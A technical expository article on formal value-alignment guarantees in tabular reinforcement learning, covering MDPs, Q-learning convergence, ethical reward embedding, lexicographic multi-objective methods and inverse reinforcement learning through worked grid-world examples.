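# Formal guarantees for value alignment in tabular reinforcement learning

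## Finite decision problems and what an alignment guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Value alignment is the problem of making such an agent act according to human values. Reinforcement learning is tabular when there are few enough situations and actions for the agent to keep a separate estimate for each combination in a table. Researchers can prove what such a simple agent will learn, and several research groups have used such proofs to argue that an agent will act on human values. The proofs use different definitions of alignment and different assumptions, but most of them start from the same model of a decision problem.

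### A robot on six cells

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

Take a delivery robot on a small grid:

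| Start | Flower bed | Door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path A | Path B | Path C |

The six cells are the states. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, stepping onto the flower bed gives a reward of -1, and every other move gives a reward of 0.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. (This technical quantity is unrelated to moral value.) With γ = 0.9, a robot that crosses the flower bed receives a reward of −1 at once and 10 one step later, so crossing has value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 at the start cell. The path around the bed takes four moves and has value 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so crossing is optimal. With γ = 0.95, crossing has value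 8.5 and the path 8.57, so the choice of γ determines whether the optimal policy crosses the flowers or goes around them.

Discounting also keeps values finite. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) shows, by summing the geometric series, that if no reward exceeds R in size, no value exceeds R/(1 − γ). The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, roughly measures how many steps ahead the robot looks.

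### Learning the table

To act well, the robot needs the optimal action values Q\*(s, a): the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′),

which has exactly one solution. Once the robot has the table, it picks the action with the largest entry in its current row.

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, finds this table without knowing the transition probabilities P. It starts from a table of zeros and changes one entry per move. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the update is

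Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where the step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. With α = ½, a first trip across the flower bed sets the entry for "start, right" to −0.5 and the entry for "flower bed, right" to 5. At that point crossing looks like a bad idea, because news of the door has travelled back only one cell. A second trip raises the two entries to 1.5 and 7.5. Repeated trips bring them to their true values, 8 and 10.

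A constant step size works here because nothing in the grid is random. If outcomes were random, the estimates would keep fluctuating with each new sample. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give the general condition for convergence. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the whole table converges to Q\* with probability 1 if, for every state-action pair, the step sizes used on visits to that pair have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. The first requirement lets an estimate move as far as necessary from a bad starting value, and the second makes the noise die out. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both.

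Their proof follows the one that Watkins and Dayan published in 1992. They use the robot's recorded history to build an artificial MDP, the action-replay process, whose optimal action values exactly equal those in the current Q-learning table. They then show that this artificial MDP approaches the real one as the history grows. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) instead proves convergence using the Robbins–Siegmund theorem from probability theory.

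The step sizes can have an infinite sum only if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes how this can fail even for a robot that occasionally chooses random actions. If some region has no exit, the robot eventually enters it and so visits everything outside only finitely many times. Meeting the condition is also a problem on this grid, because the robot then steps onto the flower bed infinitely often, whatever it finally learns about flowers. Convergence concerns only the final table and does not restrict what the robot does while learning.

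### Occupancy and regret

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. For the robot that crosses the bed it is 1 at "start, right" and 0.9 at "flower bed, right". Write d(s, a) for the occupancy measure. The expected return, meaning the policy's value from the start, is then

V = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a).

To see why, we can group the terms of the discounted sum by state and action instead of by time. The robot receives the same reward r(s, a) every time it takes action a in state s, so these rewards contribute r(s, a) times the discounted count to the sum. For the robot on the bed, the sum is 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10 = 8, as before.

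The return is thus linear in the occupancy measure. If the robot tosses a coin at the outset to choose between bed and path, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, and its return is the average of their returns, 7.645. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, even if their rewards are distributed differently across days.

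Regret is the true reward lost by following the agent's policy instead of the best one. The true reward is the reward function assumed to express what the human wants. If the flower-bed reward above is the true reward, a robot that takes the path has a regret of 0.71 at the start cell. Learning theorists also use "regret" for the running total of such losses while the agent is learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) contrasts this usage with guarantees about the final policy.

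### Four properties that go by the name of alignment

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) defines a policy as exactly aligned if it is optimal under the human's reward function. A policy meets the weaker standard of ε-value alignment if its regret is at most ε in every state.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) use a different definition in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. They keep the agent's own task and its ethical objective as separate rewards and seek an ethical-optimal policy, one that does best on the task among the policies that fully satisfy the ethical objective. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values in a stated order.

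The remaining property concerns only disasters. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, avoids causing unprecedented events of a given complexity, including bad ones.

One change to the grid distinguishes all four. Suppose a worn gas pipe runs under Path B, each step onto that cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting it, and the true reward subtracts 100 for a burst. The expected penalty is 0.1, which lowers the value of the path route from 7.29 to 7.20. Suppose also that whoever wrote the ethical objective considered the flowers but forgot the pipe. The table gives the results for three policies from the start cell.

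| Policy | Optimal under the true reward | Regret at most 1 | Ethical objective first | No catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross the flower bed | Yes | Yes (0) | No | Yes |
| Take the path | No | Yes (0.8) | Yes | No |
| Stand still | No | No (8) | No | Yes |

Standing still harms no flowers, but it is not ethical-optimal because another policy spares the flowers and also delivers the parcel. If the pipe runs under the flower bed instead, crossing is worth 7.9 and is still optimal, so the optimal policy bursts a gas pipe once in a thousand deliveries.

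Whether a policy that tramples flowers for a quicker delivery is aligned depends on whether people would trade the flowers against convenience. If a penalty of 1 correctly measures what the flowers are worth to people, then they want the robot to cross the flower bed, and taking the path wastes their time. Someone who thinks the robot should never enter the flower bed will answer that no number measures this. Theorems about MDPs cannot settle that disagreement.

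Avoiding catastrophe is also harder than keeping regret low. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) treats the chance of surviving a run as the product of the chances of surviving each step. Suppose the number of risky acts an agent takes grows with the square root of the run's length, and each act carries a 1% chance of disaster. This agent meets the usual standard in learning theory, which is that total regret grows more slowly than time. But over 10,000 steps it takes 100 risky acts, so its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and over a million steps that chance is practically zero. The paper therefore requires total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise needs two theorems for a single agent, one bounding its regret relative to the best of its mentors (trusted humans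 who can take over) and one about the events its own policy can trigger.

### Exact, in the limit, or after so many samples

A guarantee for any of these properties can have one of three strengths: exact, in the limit, or probably approximately correct (PAC). An exact guarantee holds outright for the given MDP. For instance, Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors prove facts about every optimal policy, whichever algorithm finds it. The convergence theorem for Q-learning gives a guarantee in the limit, but it doesn't bound the error in the table after any particular number of steps. Under a PAC guarantee, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ after a stated number of samples.

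An exact guarantee about optimal policies may not hold for the policy a PAC learner returns. If the penalty for the flower bed rises to 2, with the pipe back under Path B, the path is worth 7.2 and the flower bed 7, so we can prove that every optimal policy spares the flowers. A PAC learner with ε = 0.5 may still return the policy that tramples them, since that policy is only 0.2 short of optimal.

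For ordinary reinforcement learning, with no question of human values, the best tabular bound comes from Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. With S states and A actions, the number of samples that a learner needs in the worst case is proportional to

SA (1 − γ)⁻³ ε⁻² log(SA/δ).

Their method draws the same number of next-state samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and solves the estimated MDP as if it were the real one. They prove that this many samples suffice and that, up to a constant factor, no method that fixes in advance how often to sample each pair can succeed with fewer. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, and moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the main term by a thousand.

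For a problem the size of the grid, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in their theorems imply that about 29 billion samples suffice and that the hardest problem of that size requires at least about 140. The formula is therefore a good guide to how the number of samples needed grows, but not to how many a particular agent will need.

Zurek and Chen also assume that the learner can sample any state-action pair on demand and knows the reward function. An agent that must reach a state before trying actions there faces a comparable bound, which Steier gives as roughly SAH³/ε² episodes of H steps each. The known reward is the larger concession here, because Zurek and Chen's bound covers only the data needed to learn how the world works. An alignment guarantee must also include the data needed to learn what people want.

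### The assumption behind most of the proofs

Most of the results assume that some reward function on the listed states and actions expresses human values. Brown and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of values. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that a significant number of approaches encode ethics in the reward or objective, and it urged researchers to study how objectives and constraints can represent ethics at all.

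*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent unsure which ethical theory is right. The agent can weight each theory's scores for outcomes by the theory's credibility and maximise the sum, but the sum is meaningful only if the theories' scales are comparable.

People may also care how harm is distributed. An agent that commits one violation in every run has the same average as an agent that commits ten in every tenth run and none in the rest. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that no statistic linear in the occupancy measure can separate a per-run objective from an average one. An ordinary sum of rewards therefore cannot express a limit of one violation per run. They trained neural-network agents in the survival game Craftax and compared them at equal average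 return. In the worst tenth of runs, agents trained on the per-run limit averaged 1.04 violations, while agents trained on a weighted sum of task and ethical rewards averaged 2.20. Their method adds running totals of the agent's rewards to its observations. A tabular agent can use the same method, but the number of states is multiplied by the number of possible totals, and the sample bound grows with it.

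Researchers hold five views about where a guarantee of alignment should come from. The first group would have a designer write the reward so that only ethical behaviour is optimal. A second would have the agent learn the reward from people's actions or from their choices between outcomes. A third would have the agent defer to a human who can advise, correct or stop it, especially where a mistake is irreversible. A fourth would restrict what the agent may do, whatever its reward, by limiting its expected harm or blocking forbidden actions. A fifth would test the finished agent, however it was trained, with questions chosen so that a misaligned agent is unlikely to pass.

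## Designing rewards under which only ethical behaviour is optimal

Someone who deploys a learning agent may control the rewards in the environment where it learns, but not the algorithm it uses. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, bases its guarantee on those rewards. In a step called ethical embedding, it adds rewards for ethical behaviour to the agent's existing task and makes the added rewards large enough that every optimal policy is ethical. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy, such as Q-learning, then finds an ethical one.

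### Norms, praise and the agent's own task

In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a list of numbers. Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors use two. The task reward R₀ measures how well the agent does its own job. The ethical reward is R_N + R_E, where R_N is a penalty (zero or negative) for breaking norms and R_E is a bonus (zero or positive) for praiseworthy acts. Every policy therefore has a task value V₀, a norm value V_N and a praise value V_E, each an expected discounted sum as before.

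*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) draws on moral philosophy to justify using both penalties and bonuses. Some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, so a list of duties and prohibitions leaves them out. The paper defines a moral value as a set of norms and a score from −1 to 1 for how good or bad each action is. The agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks and gains the score of any action that scores above zero. Bad actions that no norm forbids are neither penalised nor rewarded.

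A policy is ethical if it reaches the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E at once. As before, an ethical-optimal policy is the ethical policy that does best at the agent's own task. All the single-value theorems assume that at least one ethical policy exists, on the grounds that "ought implies can".

This assumption is stronger than the maxim makes it sound. The agent receives only the sum R_N + R_E, so in principle it could make up for a broken norm with a good deed. Let N\* and E\* be the highest attainable values of the two parts. No policy's sum can exceed N\* + E\*, and a policy reaches that total only if both parts are at their maximum. If some policy reaches both maxima, then N\* + E\* is the best attainable sum, so every policy that maximises the sum also maximises each part, and good deeds cannot make up for violations.

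Suppose instead that the delivery robot can reach an injured person only by crossing the flower bed. The penalty for crossing is 1 and the reward for helping is 3. The robot gets the best norm value by staying off the flowers and the best praise value by crossing them, so no policy is ethical and the theorems do not apply. A robot that maximises the sum will cross. Most people would approve of that, but maximising the sum also allows enough small kindnesses to outweigh a serious violation.

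### Why a large enough weight exists

The designer multiplies the ethical reward R_N + R_E by an ethical weight w and adds it to the task reward R₀, which gives R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). The main theorem is that in any finite multi-objective MDP with at least one ethical policy, there is a weight for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

In the grid from the previous section, the task reward is 10 at the door, the ethical reward is −1 for stepping onto the flower bed, and γ = 0.9. Crossing the bed has task value 9 and ethical value −1, while the path has task value 7.29 and ethical value 0. If the ethical reward has weight w, the path is better when 7.29 > 9 − w, which holds for any w above 1.71. The proof makes the same comparison for every policy.

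1. Only deterministic policies matter, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy of this kind, and an optimal policy that randomises does so only between equally good actions. With S states and A actions there are at most Aˢ deterministic policies.
2. Let the ethical-optimal policy have task value T\* and ethical value E\*, and let ρ be an unethical policy with values T and E. By the argument about sums above, E is less than E\* from at least one state. From that state, ρ does worse than the ethical-optimal policy once w > (T − T\*)/(E\* − E). An optimal policy must be at least as good as any other from every state, so this rules ρ out.
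3. Each unethical policy has a threshold of this kind. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, there is a largest threshold, and any positive weight above it rules out all of them. With infinitely many policies, the thresholds could grow without bound and no weight would be enough.
4. The policies that remain are all ethical and have the same ethical value. The weight therefore cancels out when we compare them, and those with the highest task value are optimal.

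### Finding the smallest weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works, because they want to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, though the theorem would also hold for a much larger one. Comparing all policies one by one is impractical. Even the small grid has five cells where the robot must choose among four moves, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies.

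Their algorithm has three steps.

- **Compute the partial convex hull.** If we plot each policy as a point, with its task value on one axis and its ethical value on the other, only some points on the outer edge are optimal for any positive weight. The authors find these points with an adapted version of Convex Hull Value Iteration, an existing algorithm that solves the MDP for all the relevant weights together.
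- **Pick the two most ethical points.** As the weight rises from zero, the optimal policy moves along the edge towards higher ethical value. The runner-up in ethical value is therefore the last policy that the most ethical one has to overtake.
- **Solve for the weight at which those two are equal.** The algorithm then adds a small amount to break the tie. If the agent can start in several states, the weight must satisfy one such inequality for each of them.

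The first step takes nearly all of the running time. If the hull contains n policies, computing it takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary MDP.

### The Public Civility Game

A small grid example illustrates the method. Two agents, L and R, walk to their destinations. Garbage blocks L's way, and L can push it forward, left or right. R always walks forward, except that on the first move it stays put with probability ½. L receives 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other move. The ethical reward is 10 for pushing the garbage into a wastebasket and −10 for pushing it onto R. The discount factor is 0.7.

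Three policies lie on the partial convex hull:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal for weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unethical: shoves the garbage away regardless of R | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits R | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to a basket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The thresholds follow from setting the values of neighbouring policies equal. For the unethical and regimented policies, 4.67 − 5w = 1.43 + 1.2w gives w = 3.24/6.2 ≈ 0.52. For the regimented and ethical policies, 1.43 + 1.2w = 0.59 + 2.4w gives w = 0.84/1.2 = 0.7. Comparing the ethical policy with the unethical one gives only 4.08/7.4 ≈ 0.55, so a designer who made only that comparison would choose too small a weight and get the regimented agent.

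We can also derive the figure of 0.7 from the rewards. The published values fit a run in which the ethical policy bins the garbage on the fifth move, for a bonus worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4, and reaches the goal on the sixth. The regimented policy's values fit an agent that does this in half of its runs and walks straight to the goal on the fifth move in the other half. The deciding choice is therefore on the fifth move, where entering the goal gives 20. Binning the garbage first gives −1 immediately and 20 one move later, worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13, plus a bonus of 10w. Binning is better when 10w exceeds 7, so w must exceed 0.7.

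The guarantee covers any algorithm that finds an optimal policy, but only if the agent has the discount factor and task reward that the designer assumed. If L used a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the delay would reduce its return by 11 instead of 7, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.71 would leave the garbage on the ground.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained a Q-learning agent at weight 0.71 for 5,000 iterations. Within 1,500 episodes, its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, those of the ethical policy. At that weight the ethical policy is worth 2.294 in total and the regimented one 2.282, so the learner had to detect a difference of 0.012. They kept the step size fixed at 0.8, which doesn't satisfy the convergence condition for Q-learning in a random environment. Neither the small difference nor the fixed step size caused trouble, because the only random event, R's first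 move, is over by the time L chooses between basket and goal. The run is a good check on the arithmetic, but the case is too easy to show much about learning.

### Several values in a fixed order

People care about more than one moral value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues therefore start from a value system, a list of values in order of priority. They treat the agent's own task as one more value, "achievement", which cannot come first. A policy is ethical if it is lexicographically optimal, meaning that it maximises the top value, then maximises the next value among the policies that tie on the top one, and so on down the list.

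They prove that in any finite multi-objective MDP, some set of positive weights makes every optimal policy ethical in this sense. For two values, the argument is the one above. For three, they first find weights that combine the lower two values into a single reward that preserves their order. They then treat this combined reward as the task and the top value as the ethics. Repeating this step extends the proof to any number of values.

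Ranking the values also removes the need to assume that one policy can maximise them all at once. A lexicographic optimum always exists, because the agent maximises each value only over the policies that remain after maximising the higher-ranked ones. In the rescue example, a designer who ranks helping people above sparing flowers gets a robot that crosses the flower bed. The drawback is that the designer must settle every conflict in advance, and no gain in a lower value, however large, can make up for a loss in a higher one.

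Finding the weights involves computing the partial convex hull, sorting its policies by the value system, and solving a linear programme that requires the ethical policy to beat every other policy on the hull. The test case is a simulated car that must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. The value system ranks safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car receives 14 for arriving, −1 for every other step, and −10 in the relevant value for each pedestrian or bump it hits.

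The hull contains 14 policies. The one that ignores ethics scores 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety, while the ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety. The linear programme returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the ethical policy.

Safety is the top value but, oddly, has the smallest weight. With these weights, the penalty is 7.5 for hitting a bump and 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The linear programme minimises the total value of the ethical policy, which is 6 whatever the weights on comfort and safety, because the policy scores 0 on both. All workable pairs of weights are therefore equally optimal. The choice does no harm in this street, since the car can always avoid both pedestrians and bumps. In a street where it had to hit one or the other, the same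 weights would favour hitting the pedestrian. The weights encode the value system only for the MDP they were computed from, so a designer who changes the map has to recompute them.

That computation soon becomes expensive. The authors measured it on WalkRoom, a synthetic grid with one dimension for each value. With seven cells in each dimension, the average times were:

| Values | States | Time to compute the hull |
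| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values tested, 13 took more than ten hours. Sorting the policies and solving the linear programme took about a hundredth of a second, even with seven values. A new order of priority requires repeating only these two steps, so a designer who has already computed the hull can compare many orders with very little extra computation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report in their 2026 journal article on value systems that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose using multi-objective methods to design an organisation's protocols and to train its members when its values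 conflict.

### Several agents at once

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, avoid this difficulty by using dominant policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. They prove that if every agent has a policy that is dominant for the ethical objective and, among ethical policies, also dominant for the agent's own task, then some ethical weight makes these policies dominant under the combined reward. The proof again raises the weight until none of the finitely many unethical policies is optimal.

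The weight is computed by fixing all agents but one at their ethical policies and solving the resulting single-agent problem. This is repeated for each agent, and the largest weight is kept. The shortcut is valid only if an agent's best policy when the others behave ethically is also its best policy when they don't. It is intended for situations where a few agents can meet the ethical goal for all, such as when a child is drowning in a pond and needs only one rescuer.

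One example is a game in which two agents gather apples and share a donation box. Each needs 10 apples to survive, and one is better at gathering. An agent that already has 10 apples receives an ethical penalty of 1 for taking from the box, and an agent with more than 10 receives an ethical bonus of 0.7 for each apple it donates while the box has room. With a box that holds five apples, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 on the ethical rewards and the stronger one needed 1.6, so both were trained with 2.6. Both agents survived in all 50 simulations when trained with the ethical rewards, compared with 40% of 50 simulations when trained without them.

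The rules given for this game suggest that it does not meet the conditions of the theorem, although the paper argues informally that it does. When the box is full, a well-off agent can take an apple out, incur the penalty, and put the apple back for the bonus. This raises its praise value and lowers its norm value, so no policy maximises both.

The agents had no reason to learn this trick, because the bonus is smaller than the penalty. The paper claims that a bonus of 2.34 would have produced the same behaviour, citing a theorem that rescaling the ethical rewards doesn't change which policies are ethical. But with the paper's discount factor of 0.8, each round trip of an apple would then earn −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87 in ethical reward, so the agents would gain by moving apples in and out of the box. The theorem holds only where an ethical policy exists. Even the people who stated this condition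 missed that it fails here, in a game with only two agents and one box.

### Giving the learner the ranking instead

Instead of computing weights, one can keep the objectives separate and use a learner that ranks them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate, 2022) presents algorithms of this type and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) also favours multi-objective methods, arguing that a single scalar reward may be inadequate when values conflict.

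A lexicographic learner needs no convex hull, and its priorities stay the same when the map changes. A car that ranks safety first will choose the bump over the pedestrian on any street. The drawback is that someone has to install the right learner and set its priorities in the right order. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this in the apple game. When the agents ranked the ethical objective first, both survived, although the stronger gatherer ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When the agents ranked their own objective first, only the stronger one survived. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design environments because they assume that other people will choose the agents' algorithms. That argument has little force for someone who builds both the agent and the environment.

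Giving ethics strict priority can prevent a robot from doing its task at all, whichever method enforces the priority. Suppose every route to the door carries some minute risk to the flowers, so that delivering the parcel has task value 7.29 and ethical value −0.000001. Standing still has ethical value 0, which makes it the only ethical behaviour, so a robot that puts the norm first never delivers anything. A weighted reward has the same result once the weight exceeds about 7.3 million, as the embedding theorem would require here. A designer who finds this unacceptable wants a trade-off between protecting flowers and delivering parcels, which the definition of an ethical-optimal policy rules out.

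*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines the axioms behind strict priority. Standard expected utility theory includes a continuity axiom, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would accept no chance of a violation, however small, in return for a faster delivery rejects this axiom, and no single utility scale can represent their preferences. The paper characterises the preferences that need a list of rewards compared lexicographically.

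Their result is compatible with the embedding theorem. In any given finite MDP, there is a smallest ethical difference between an ethical policy and an unethical deterministic one, and a finite weight can compensate for its size. Across all MDPs, that difference can be arbitrarily small, so no single weight works for all of them.

### A demand that no Markov reward expresses

Both approaches start from Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of whole histories. It proves that each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

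For example, a robot at a counter serves visitors from two towns, X and Y, who arrive alternately. It gives each visitor either a short or a long service. The only ethical requirement is to treat the two towns alike, so the policies "always short" and "always long" are acceptable, but the two that favour one town are not.

No choice of rewards makes both fair policies better than both unfair ones. The robot's actions do not affect who comes next, so the value of a policy is a discounted sum of its rewards from serving X and from serving Y. The sum of the two fair policies' values contains the rewards for short and long service to X and for short and long service to Y. The sum of the two unfair policies' values contains the same four terms. The two sums are therefore equal, but the fair sum would have to be larger if both fair policies were better than both unfair ones.

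Keeping several rewards separate and comparing their totals lexicographically doesn't help either, because the same equation holds for each reward and leads to the same contradiction.

A designer can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to reward long service everywhere, so that only one of the two fair policies is optimal. The second is to add the previous visitor's treatment to the state, so that a norm can penalise a change in treatment. This makes the table larger, as the running totals did in the previous section. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward when one exists and report when none does.

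The embedding theorem cannot run into this problem because it defines ethical policies as those that maximise the given rewards R_N and R_E, and so assumes that a reward expressing the ethics exists. Someone who wants equal treatment runs into the problem earlier, when trying to write down R_N.

### Who writes the ethical reward

An obvious objection is that the method assumes the designer has already solved most of the value alignment problem. It requires the designer to specify, for every state and action, which norms apply and how praiseworthy the act is, and making an agent obey such a specification is the easier part. The guarantee also holds for a bad specification, so if the designer forgot the gas pipe, the robot would provably spare the flowers but sometimes burst the pipe.

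Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors divide value alignment into reward specification and ethical embedding, and claim guarantees only for the embedding. In the multi-agent paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that if a malicious designer supplied a wrong ethical reward, the agents would pursue it as though it were right, and they recommend that an expert in ethics oversee any real-world use.

In a 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues turn a list of norms and scores into rewards and prove that an agent which maximises these rewards obeys the norms and acts as praiseworthily as possible. The proof is sound, but it assumes that somebody has already written the norms and scores, and that the norms don't contradict each other. On moral dilemmas, they follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that when there are good arguments for every option, a machine that picks the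 wrong one does no more harm than a person would.

Separating the two steps is reasonable. Earlier designers tuned the weights by hand and could not be sure that the agent would follow even a perfect specification. The embedding theorem solves that problem for finite MDPs. The theorem is most useful where the norms are few and uncontroversial. The paper's example is a robot sent to buy something, which should never steal it. The penalty for breaking such a norm is easy to write, but it is hard to make sure that no task reward ever outweighs it.

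The approach is much less useful where people cannot state their values in advance, or would state them differently in different situations. A designer could then try to infer the ethical reward from people's behaviour. The 2022 article warns that an agent trained this way may learn human habits instead of human ethics, but for many values there may be no one who can write an explicit specification.

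## Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

People can often demonstrate or recognise good behaviour without being able to write a reward for it. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) note in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people are uncomfortable describing their intent but much more comfortable demonstrating what they believe is right. Some researchers therefore have the agent estimate the true reward from people's demonstrations or comparisons, and prove how much data the agent needs to bring the error below a given size.

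Proofs about reward learning need a human model, an assumed rule that links a person's values to the choices the agent observes. For demonstrations, the usual rule is that the person acts optimally under the true reward. For comparisons, the usual rule is that the person tends to pick the run with the higher true reward, and more reliably when the gap is larger. Each guarantee below holds only if the person follows the rule it assumes, and real people may follow neither.

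### The rewards that fit a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an MDP without a reward and a demonstrator's policy, called the expert's policy. The task is to find a reward under which that policy is optimal. There are always many such rewards. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi et al., 2021) therefore studies the whole set of compatible rewards and postpones the choice among them. We can derive a formula for this set in three steps.

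1. Suppose the reward r is compatible. Let V(s) be the expert's value at state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and then following the expert. Then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
2. The expert is optimal exactly when no single deviation helps. Let L(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a) be the loss from deviating to a. It must be zero for every action the expert takes and at least zero for every other action.
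3. Substituting Q = V − L into the first equation gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a).

Conversely, for any values V and any losses that are zero for the expert's actions and non-negative elsewhere, the formula gives a reward under which the expert's values are V and no deviation improves on them. The formula therefore produces exactly the compatible rewards.

Suppose a person delivers the parcel on the six-cell grid by taking the path, and the true penalty for the flower bed is 2. The start cell has value 7.29, the flower bed has value 10, and crossing has a loss of 0.29. The formula gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 10 − 0.29 = −2 for stepping onto the flowers, which matches the true penalty. We can also set V to zero everywhere and assign a loss of 1 to every move the person doesn't make. The resulting reward is also compatible, although it gives no weight to flowers or parcels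 and only penalises departures from the person's habits.

The grid has five cells with four moves each, so its reward table has 20 entries. The formula also has 20 free numbers: five values and 15 losses for the moves the person avoids. Each choice of these numbers gives a different reward. Even a demonstration covering every cell therefore yields 15 inequalities and no equations. If the flower penalty were the only unknown reward, the robot would learn that it is at least 1.71, the same threshold as for the ethical weight in the previous section. Penalties of 2 and 2,000 would fit the demonstration equally well.

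### Estimating the set from samples

A learner usually has to estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy as well. In the 2023 analysis by Metelli and colleagues, the learner can query any state, action and time step, and receives a random next state and the action the expert would take. Tasks last H steps without discounting, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner estimates all probabilities by counting, then computes the set of rewards compatible with the estimated problem.

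The estimate is ε-accurate if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every entry, and vice versa. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two directions of a similar requirement to recall and precision. Recall ensures that the estimated set includes a reward close to the true one, and precision ensures that it includes no reward far from every reward in the true set.

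Small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the set of compatible rewards. If we keep a compatible reward's V and L but replace P with its estimate, each entry of the reward changes by at most the error in the next-state distribution times the largest value, which is at most H. Some entries may then fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, but scaling the whole table down brings them back without changing which policies are optimal.

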